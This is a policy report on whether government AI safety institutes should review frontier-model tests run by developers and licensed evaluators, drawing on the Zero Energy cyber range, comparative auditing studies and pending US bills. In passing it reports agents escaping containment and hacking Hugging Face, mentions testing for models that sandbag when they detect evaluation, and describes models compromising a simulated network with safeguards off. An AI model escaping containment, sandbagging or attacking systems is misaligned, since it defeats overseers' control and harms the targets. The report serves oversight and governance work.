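# Safety institutes as reviewers of frontier AI tests run by developers and accredited firms

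## What it means for a safety institute to review tests instead of running them

A safety institute is a government body that assesses frontier models, the most capable AI models. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. Both have worked mainly by testing models themselves. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic gives the institute access to a new model, often before its public release, and the institute's scientists try to find out how much harm someone could do with it.

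In the reviewer model, developers and outside firms run the tests instead of the institute, which sets requirements for the tests, audits the methods and repeats a selection of the results. The primary tester is whoever designs and runs a test and holds the raw results. A small staff can probably review more tests than it can run, but the state then learns about a dangerous model mostly from other people's reports. Most disputes about the reviewer model are about whether the added capacity justifies this loss of firsthand information, and settling that requires some idea of what a test involves.

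### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. Designing one begins with identifying a threat. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from AISI's first year of work, describes mapping the paths by which a capability, such as writing certain kinds of code, could lead to real damage, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. AISI uses those paths to pick out capabilities that would signal severe risk. When it wrote the post, it hoped eventually to fix in advance which test results would indicate unacceptable risk.

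The next step is choosing the type of test. Automated question sets cover many topics with little effort. In agent tasks, the model works through many steps alone inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a budget. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand. Uplift studies measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. AISI planned to use these in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, a standard round with manual work takes one to two weeks, and a full round with expert red teaming can take several weeks. A model moves up a tier only if the earlier tests turn up something worrying, so a false negative early on could end the inquiry, a problem AISI listed among its open questions.

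A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows the whole sequence. The threat is an attacker who has a model attack a well-defended company on its own. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI and the security company SpecterOps built a simulated network, Zero Energy, for a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's domains. To succeed, it had to recover the password hash of the administrator account in the research domain, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra recovered the hash in every completed run, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

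The score is harder to interpret. The models ran without their safeguards because the test was meant to measure their ability, not the strength of the safeguards. This is part of elicitation, the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools and fine-tuning to bring out a model's full ability. AISI thought that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human helper could all have improved the results, and it called them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But the score could also overstate the models' ability, because the network had no human defenders, one of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

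Even the headline figures can mislead. Help Net Security reported that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* gave 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, presumably for a single run. A reader who saw only the second pair would think the attack was about three times as fast and cheap as it typically was.

The release decision was OpenAI's, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its results. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help, and that users wanting wider access had to pass an extra security check. A test result of this kind does not by itself stop a release, but it can inform the release decision and the people who must defend networks afterwards. The NCSC, for example,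 told British organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

### Who does what

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides every audit of an AI system, a term it uses broadly to include evaluations, into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, developing the test means choosing or writing the set so that its metric fits the purpose, and packaging it as software. Collecting the evidence means running the model on the benchmark, which can take substantial engineering. Judging it means reading the performance data, deciding whether to ask for more tests or for corrections, and writing the report.

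The same division applies to Zero Energy, where AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, then ran the models, then weighed the caveats. The table shows how the work shifts when the institute becomes a reviewer.

| Step | Institute as primary tester | Institute as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the test | Institute staff write the threat model, build the tasks and set the threshold | The institute states what a test must cover; a developer or firm builds it |
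| Collecting evidence | Institute staff run the model and keep the transcripts | The developer or firm runs the model and keeps the transcripts |
| Judging the evidence | The institute interprets results it produced | The developer or firm draws the first conclusion; the institute checks the method, repeats some runs, and accepts or disputes it |

The middle row matters most. A reviewer has much less first-hand evidence, meaning results that the institute produced itself on a model it had access to. AISI could report the misconfigured router because it had built the network and had its own record of what the models did there. If a private firm had run the test, the score would have looked the same, and AISI would have learned of the flaw only if the firm noticed and reported it or an auditor later found it in the logs.

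### The reviewer's four jobs

A reviewing institute first has to set requirements. For a test like Zero Energy, these might specify how many runs the tester makes, how much compute the model gets, whether the safeguards are off, and which departures from the plan the tester must disclose. Without such rules, two firms could give the same model very different amounts of compute and report opposite results in good faith. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) goes some way toward setting them. It sets out practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

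The institute, or a body working with it, also has to decide whose tests count. A third-party evaluator is an organization outside both the developer and the state that tests models or assesses a developer's safety practices. Accreditation is formal recognition that such a firm is competent and independent enough for a given kind of test, while a license is legal permission to do it. California law and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, call a recognized private evaluator an independent verification organization (IVO). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) proposed that AISI help write the requirements for firms that test AI for critical national infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. They conceded that this would go beyond AISI's current remit as a research body and require a political decision.

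A method audit checks how a tester produced a result by examining documents, code and transcripts, without running the test again. Testers may be tempted to leave out the transcripts. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave an example in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If an AI agent is asked to book a flight, a check of the final booking can show success even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way. AISI's own practice suggests that an auditor would also want to see a written plan. Before it receives a model, the institute writes down its methods, scoring rules, plans for elicitation and the form its claims will take. If an outside tester did the same, the auditor could compare the plan with the logs.

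Replication means independently rerunning a reported test to see whether the result holds. It is the part of a reviewer's job that still requires running tests. To repeat a cyber test, an institute needs the model, the computing power, the test environment and people who know how to get the best performance from an agent. It may also need the same depth of access as the original tester. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, gray-box access adds some internals or controls, and white-box access opens its full internals. In its early post, AISI asked developers for a version of each model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model. If the developer's own staff had these and the institute does not, it may fail to reproduce a true result.

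Review saves an institute resources because it runs fewer tests itself, so the savings shrink as it replicates more of them. If it replicated every test, it would be a primary tester again and would also have the paperwork of review.

### Arrangements in between

Few industries leave auditing entirely to public bodies or entirely to private ones. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in developing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state judges only the auditors. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants falls between the two. All parties help to develop the audits, public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies alone judge it. Stein and colleagues describe who does the work and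 under what conditions, but they state that they did not measure how well each regime performs. Their study can therefore show that mixed regimes are normal, but not that a given mixture would be safe for AI.

They recommend a mixture for AI too. Public bodies would take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access, and a private market under public oversight would handle much of the rest. They suggest that some tests could be run by a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. They also advise safety institutes to both run critical tests and review the audits of others, partly because institutes build the expertise to judge tests by running them. If that is right, an institute that runs fewer tests to save capacity may later become worse at reviewing them.

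### How the institutes came to test models themselves

The UK set up its institute, AISI, in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. AISI is a directorate of the government's science and technology department and describes itself as the first state-backed organization dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. In its first year or so it reported results for four large language models, ran several tests before release, and began to organize joint testing with its US counterpart. It tested in-house partly to be independent of the developers and partly because a state body can draw on national security knowledge that private firms lack. It also thought the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to certify that a model is safe. This matters for an institute that reviews tests, because accrediting firms to run them presumes some agreement about what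 a good test is.

AISI's access to models depended on goodwill because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that it can no longer take privileged access for granted, and they note that putting less emphasis on testing before release would free capacity. AISI would still need access after such a shift, since a reviewer that replicates results needs the models too.

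The US center also began with voluntary cooperation. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new unit in the Commerce Department, which began working with OpenAI and Anthropic in those years. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for testing before release. Within a week the announcement was gone from its website, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June then told agencies to draw up a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The White House declared the framework final on 3 August but did not publish it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework,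 keeps details under wraps* (2026).

Days after the administration signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center continued its internal testing. The White House had also pushed out one of the center's directors in April, days after he started, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that Raman, who heads the center's parent office in the Commerce Department, would stand in until the administration found a permanent director.

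It had not found one by 8 November, when AP reported that the center had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had published no research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Congress may still change the center's role. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Representative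 Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act after the Democrats won both chambers.

Meanwhile, the United States is developing the private half of a reviewer model. Under a White House accord of late September, technology companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has since suggested that such auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. For now, developers can limit what their evaluators see, and can drop them. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked AP what role government testing plays if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. Representative Josh Gottheimer,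 who wants mandatory government reviews, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the state. The United States could end up with something like the reviewer model but no working reviewer, because the public body best placed to check the private testers has an acting head, a small budget and no permission to publish what it finds.

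## Which tests a state institute can leave to others

An institute that plans to hand tests over has to decide which ones it does not need to run itself. Stein and colleagues propose a three-step method for deciding this, based on their comparison of nine industries.

The first step is to judge how critical a test is, based on how badly a failure could hurt people outside the company, how uncertain the risk is, how much effort it takes to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is that an auditor would see. A critical test should go to a public body or an auditor appointed by one. A developer may pick its own auditor only if experts understand the risk well and the testing procedure is standard.

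The second step is about efficiency. For less critical tests, it matters more who already has the staff, skills and access, or could get them soonest. The number of tests matters too, because a public body can keep up with a handful of large companies but not with thousands of products.

The last step is to match the test to one of the four types of auditor that Stein and colleagues describe. Public bodies face public scrutiny and can get security clearances, but they expand slowly. Firms appointed by a public body bring specialist skills and have a reason to do good work, because they want to be appointed again. Firms selected by the developer can grow quickly with demand, but they have a reason to be lenient, because they want repeat business. The developer's own staff know the product best, but they share the company's interest in a good result. These types are idealized. For example,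 many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting.

### What nine industries do

Stein and colleagues chose fast-innovating industries that governments class as critical infrastructure, and picked a typical product or security system in each. Eight of the cases are American, and the audits of large online platforms are European. To find out who audits each case, they searched Google and asked ChatGPT, kept the names that both returned, and looked up each body's role on its website and, where necessary, in federal law.

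They then scored each industry with rough proxies. For harm, they looked up a relevant accident in the UK's National Risk Register. For uncertainty, they used the number of pages of international standards and the share of standards still in draft. They rated verification cost high if an audit requires experiments on the product in real use, and low if it needs only a simulation. For sensitivity, they used the strictest secrecy rule that applies to information about the product. The table gives their ratings, the average of those ratings (low = 1, medium = 2, high = 3), and their ranking of the industries by how much of the auditing public bodies do.

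| Industry | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of verifying | Sensitivity | Average | Rank by public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | High | Medium | Medium | High | 2.5 | 1 |
| Aviation | Medium | Medium | High | High | 2.5 | 2 |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | 2.25 | 3 |
| Large online platforms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 1.75 | 4 |
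| Defense contractor cybersecurity | Medium | Low | Low | High | 1.75 | 5 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | High | Low | Low | High | 2.0 | 6 |
| Radio-frequency devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | 1.75 | 7 |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | 1.5 | 8 |
| Risk ratings of securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | 1.5 | 9 |

The two ends of the table fit the theory, since public bodies do the most auditing where criticality is highest and the least where it is lowest. The middle fits less well, because power grids are rated more critical than online platforms, yet the state does less of their auditing. Market concentration, which Stein and colleagues also include in their comparison, explains part of this. A few companies own the large platforms, so a public body can keep up with the audits.

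Some of the ratings are also unreliable. The accidents chosen for medical software and online platforms have the same entry, a limited impact with a probability of 1 to 5 percent, but Stein and colleagues rated medical software high for harm and online platforms low. A low harm rating would reduce the score for medical software from 2.25 to 1.75. Stein and colleagues also say that radio devices are audited privately partly because the information involved is not very sensitive, but they rate its sensitivity as high in their table. The contrast between nuclear plants and company accounts seems more reliable than the exact order of the cases between them.

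A more basic limit is that the study does not measure whether these regimes work. States may audit nuclear plants themselves because that is safer, or because of how the industry developed and which government department happened to have the experts. Stein and colleagues acknowledge such historical causes. Following a theory of hybrid organizations, they assume that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the industry's conditions, and their nine cases illustrate this assumption without testing it.

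### What follows for AI

Stein and colleagues' scoring is inconclusive for AI. They thought harm could be low or high depending on how the industry develops, and they left the other three factors open as well. AI's average score across the four criticality factors could therefore be anywhere from 1.5, the same as company accounts, to 3.0, higher than any of the nine industries. Their recommendations depend on policymakers accepting that the risks are potentially critical, which is easier after AISI's Zero Energy test, at least for cyberattacks.

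Stein and colleagues recommend dividing AI audits between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would take part in tests that concern critical risks, need gray-box or white-box access and expose sensitive information. Private firms would handle most governance audits, which check how a company manages risk, who is responsible for what and whether it has emergency plans. They would also handle most security audits, which check a company's defenses against theft and intrusion, and most black-box tests, such as benchmarks. Other industries have long experience with governance and security audits, and benchmarks are fairly standardized and reveal little dangerous information. The state would oversee the private auditors by accrediting them, setting quality standards and penalizing firms that fall short.

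Stein and colleagues' proposal supports only part of the reviewer model, because it would keep the institute directly involved in critical tests that need access to a model's internals. This is partly why they estimate that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of auditing staff.

The division of tests can change over time. In several of the case studies, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies first learned from continued access to company information, then wrote more standardized guidelines, and gradually let private auditors take over work they had done themselves. A safety institute could do the same by running a new kind of test until the method is settled and then handing it over. Deciding when a method is settled takes judgment, and a regulator under pressure to save money may decide too early.

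### The case for mostly private auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would leave much more to others. It proposes that private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum requirements for independence and competence, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent or misleading audits. The proposal follows financial auditing, where private firms examine the accounts and public authorities write and enforce the rules. Several authors work for organizations that could win such business, including the model evaluators METR and Apollo Research. This is a reason to examine each part of the argument closely, though it does not make the argument wrong.

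Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can adapt to new kinds of AI models and risks as quickly as private firms. This is plausible for hiring and inventing new methods, but less obvious for the tests themselves. AISI planned to finish even a full round with expert red teaming in several weeks, whereas the more thorough private audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would take months. The comparison is imperfect because those audits cover a company's practices as well as its models. Private testing has also had trouble keeping up. Brundage and colleagues' survey of practice up to December 2025 found that most outside assessments were one-off, and that companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators the access to test them again.

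The argument for specialization is stronger in some countries than in others. Brundage and colleagues point out that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough people with the right skills. The US center has this problem. But public bodies can build expertise when a risk matters enough to voters. Stein and colleagues note that agencies have done so even while competing with companies for talent, and that technical specialists make up more than 70 percent of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. Brundage and colleagues also credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

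Access is the weakest argument for leaving tests to others. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing requires sustained access to confidential model details, company processes and data, which they think governments find hard to get. Yet their survey found that most private evaluators had only black-box access, while a small but growing number of projects with government institutes had deeper access, for instance to internal documents or the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Private evaluators also depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. AISI depends on goodwill too, as its 17 days without new models showed. A legal right to access would secure it lastingly for either kind of tester, and a state can give that right to its own institute as easily as to a private firm.

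The remaining argument for leaving tests to others is that it limits the government's power. A government already regulates AI companies, enforces the law against them and uses their models for national security. If it also did all the testing, it would control most of what the public learns about dangerous models. The publication ban on the US center supports this worry. A government would find it harder to silence private auditors who had their own right to publish.

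But private auditing spreads power only if the auditors are independent of the companies. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. Frontier AI also has few large clients. When Stein and colleagues scored the industry, they assumed six developers, two of which each held a quarter of the market. An auditor that lost one of those two might not survive. Brundage and colleagues propose protections including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit. Until such protections exist, private auditing could give developers more influence over the evidence than they have when a public institute tests their models.

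Brundage and colleagues' reasons are therefore strongest for audits of whole companies, which need many different skills and which a small institute could hardly do alone. They are weaker for dangerous-capability tests that require deep access. Even Brundage and colleagues' plan would probably need government involvement at the highest of its four levels of assurance, for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

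### Who should build the test

One organization can design a test and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers four arrangements for designing tests. The institute can build a test alone, build it with contracted experts, fund outsiders to build it, or leave it to the AI company.

They announce nine criteria for choosing between these arrangements, of which they number eight. Four concern the risk:

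- the expertise it demands
- the secrecy of the information involved
- the urgency of having a test at all
- how far the builder's incentives favor preventing the harm

The other four concern the method:

- the depth of model access that the builder needs
- the cost of development
- the technical skill it takes
- how easily others can verify that the finished test works

Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two rounds. The institute first rules out anyone without the skills, money, clearance or access to build the test. It then asks which of the remaining candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough given how serious the risk is. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, as an AI company does with its own model, the institute also asks whether a public body would notice if the test did not work, and how long that would take.

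This last check is probably the most useful idea in the memo for a reviewing institute. A developer with a strong interest in passing can still safely be left to build a test if the institute can quickly find out whether the test is too easy. Without that check, the developer's expertise does little to make the test trustworthy.

Some of the criteria, such as access and secrecy, also matter less often than one might expect. A firm can sometimes build a test on one model and apply it to others without special access to those others. Much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, since a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems. But building a test can be hard to separate from running it, because some methods have to be adjusted to each model, and anyone who interprets a result may need to know in detail how the test was built.

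Thurnherr and colleagues do not say how to weigh the criteria against each other, and they warn that their framework is not detailed enough to decide every case. They adapted part of it from Stein and colleagues. Merlin Stein contributed to both papers, and Robert Trager is an author of both and of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Agreement among the three papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

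### Sorting four tests

Four examples show what these methods imply in practice. Each is rated on the four criticality factors, using the same scale of 1 to 3. The ratings are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably set any of them a point higher or lower.

| Test | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of verifying | Sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cyber benchmark | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
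| Audit of model-weight security | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Biology uplift trial with human participants | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Test of model behavior that needs internal access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The automated cyber benchmark is the easiest to hand over. A firm gives the model a fixed set of hacking tasks through its ordinary interface, and software scores the answers. The possible harm is severe, but the test is easy to check and discloses little. Its average matches that of power grid cybersecurity, where the state mostly just develops the standards. Both Stein et al. and Brundage et al. would use a private firm under public oversight. For black-box cyber tests, Thurnherr et al. would have the institute fund several outside builders and perhaps require AI companies to build some tests that others can verify. The institute would still have to watch for benchmark questions that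 have leaked into a model's training data, which would inflate its score. Zero Energy is also a cyber test, but it would not belong in this group because AISI ran the models without their safeguards, which requires more than ordinary access.

It is harder to decide who should audit the security of model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The auditor examines where the company stores them, who can reach them and whether an attacker could get in. Stein and colleagues generally leave security audits to private firms because the methods are mature and many professionals have the skills. But they also call information about AI security sensitive, and they make an exception for certain kinds of security audit without saying exactly which. Audits of weight security seem to fit this exception,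 since a foreign intelligence service could use a full report to work out where to attack.

By the ratings above, this audit belongs with nuclear cybersecurity, where only public bodies judge the evidence. Brundage and colleagues would still use private auditors, but would divide the most sensitive material among them and have them work on company premises or on monitored devices. They also warn that a company can protect its public service well while leaving the systems that store its weights exposed, so an audit of the public service alone would miss the larger danger. Thurnherr and colleagues' criteria are for tests of models, so they offer little help here. A sensible compromise would be for an accredited firm with cleared staff to do the technical work, and for officials to read the full findings and decide whether the defenses are good enough.

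The frameworks give different answers on the biology uplift trial. Under the three-step logic, the trial is critical, so a public body or an auditor appointed by that body should be in charge. But Stein and colleagues' recommendation for public involvement also mentions gray-box or white-box access, which a trial of a released model does not need. Thurnherr and colleagues discuss almost the same case and propose funding several outside groups to develop such studies, possibly alongside studies that AI companies must develop themselves. They assume that development would be fairly cheap, but running the trial takes participants, supervision and time, so an institute that doubts the result cannot easily repeat it. That weakens the case for leaving the trial to the developer. The institute could instead choose and pay an outside team, and agree on the design before the first participant starts.

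The sharpest disagreement is over behavioral tests that need access to a model's internals, such as testing whether a model deliberately does worse when it recognizes that it is being tested. The model's answers alone may not settle this, so the tester might examine its internal activity or retrain it to see whether hidden abilities appear. Stein and colleagues want a public body directly involved, perhaps as part of a joint team, while Brundage and colleagues would give this work to accredited private auditors. Under the criteria of Thurnherr and colleagues, the developer is the most capable candidate because it has the access and knows the model, but it also has the most to gain from a reassuring answer. They suggest that outside researchers could work on the company's own servers, which would make more candidates capable of running the test without releasing the weights.

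Stein and colleagues have the better case here, at least while the methods are new. An institute that wanted to check a private auditor's conclusion would need much the same access and skills as the auditor, so it would save little by staying out of the original test. It would also see the evidence later and in less detail. But an institute can take part only if the developer gives officials access to its model, and AISI still has no legal power to require that.

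## The legal powers a reviewing institute needs

An institute that tests models itself notices at once when a developer refuses access, because it has nothing to test. A reviewer is easier to mislead, since it can receive a complete-looking report without knowing what the tester left out. To do its job without relying on goodwill, it needs five legal powers:

- to demand the methods and raw data behind a result, including the transcripts
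- to obtain the model, with the same depth of access as the original tester, so that it can repeat a test
- to withdraw an evaluator's license
- to act on a bad result, for instance by ordering a developer to fix a safeguard or delay a release
- to hear in confidence from people who work for developers and evaluators

Lacking one of these powers can make the others harder to use. For example, an institute that can withdraw a license but cannot repeat a test will seldom have strong enough evidence to justify a withdrawal.

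### What the FRONTIER Act would grant

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license IVOs. The bill covers catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

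A developer's duties would grow with its size, and each tier would also carry the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the under secretary; hire an outside auditor every year |
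| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. A small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would therefore stay outside the upper tiers.

In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial stake in the developer, but it doesn't need a license. The IVO, by contrast, judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment is broad enough that two competent IVOs could disagree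 even if they had the same test results.

The bill does not require either of them to run a model. It defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. An applicant for a license must list the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and the under secretary could require certain tests by regulation. Without such a rule, an IVO could probably do much of its work from the developer's own results.

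The bill is strongest on access to methods and raw data. A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO must disclose any material limit on what it could see. The under secretary can then demand the unredacted report and the supporting materials, which the developer and the IVO must both keep for at least five years. The bill does not define supporting materials, so the regulations would need to state that they include transcripts and failed runs. The clauses on the annual audit are also confusing, because one gives the under secretary the redacted audit report on request, while another makes the developer send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

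No clause in the bill lets the department's own staff take a model and test it. If an IVO reports that a new model cannot carry out a difficult cyberattack and the under secretary doubts the finding, the under secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" it. But a licensed IVO would do that assessment, and the bill does not require it to be a different IVO from the one that made the report.

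This gap could also matter in an emergency. Before the secretary of commerce can make the formal finding needed for a final order restricting a model, the department must apply any methods the secretary has published for judging the risk in question. Without a right of access, the department would have to rely on the developer's cooperation or on other people's data.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that, under an earlier draft, the existing US center would oversee the rules and receive $300 million over three years. The July bill does not mention the center, and the only money it raises for the under secretary's work is a fee to cover registration. The sponsors had split the draft into separate bills, so funding could still come from another bill.

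**The evaluator's license.** The under secretary would have to revoke a license if, among other things, the IVO had misled the government about its methods, lost its independence from the AI industry or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could defend itself by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer had failed to carry out. This defense would give IVOs a reason to report problems, but to protect their licenses they might also recommend more fixes than necessary.

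The license matters because the state and the public would have few other ways to hold an IVO to account. The bill's fines for breaching the verification rules apply to developers. An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could show, by clear and convincing evidence, that its willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury.

The threat of revocation is credible only if other firms can take over the work. If there were only two or three IVOs, revoking one's license might leave a large developer without an assessor. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, the barriers to entry and their independence from the industry. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, which may be too early because the market could have barely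 started operating. The under secretary would have about six months to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would then have a year from the first license to retain an IVO.

When an IVO finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. A developer that refuses access or fails to respond can be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice, but the regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances.

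An IVO that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the risk within 72 hours. The secretary of commerce could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and follow this with a renewable 90-day order. A company that broke the order could pay $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke it could go to prison.

This leaves the government few options between giving advice and using emergency powers. An IVO might find that a company's safeguards were poor well before anyone could call the danger imminent. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early.

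### The case for mandatory government review

Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the government examine the model itself. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

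Gottheimer has doubts about outside testers' capacity and security clearances. He also argues that voluntary testing is no substitute for national security oversight and that officials should see powerful models before users do. He says his plan "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation", as quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

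The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are more concerned about adaptability and the burden on companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said that rules must keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation, and that his bill therefore focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He thinks competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than a statute can, and the government can remove those whose work fails.

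OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, the first time it has backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support improves the bill's chances of passing but is weak evidence that the audits would be demanding, since a company may prefer an assessor it hires to an agency that can delay its product.

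Gottheimer's point about clearances is hard to answer for tests of weapons knowledge. A reviewer without access to secret information may not be able to tell how close a model's answer comes to a working design. His point about capacity is weaker because the government is short of capacity too. AISI expected a full round of testing to take several weeks, so a prepared team could probably review one model in 30 days. If several developers submitted models in the same month, though, some could go through unreviewed for lack of staff.

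A review before release can also come too late to catch dangers that arise while a developer is still training or testing a model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act covers a developer's internal use of its models as well as their release, which is probably its greatest advantage over Gottheimer's bill.

The two approaches could work together, with IVOs watching companies all year and the NSA running the tests that require secret knowledge. Combining the bills would take careful drafting, because the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the Act's section on emergency orders, so an NSA veto on the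 same grounds might be invalid.

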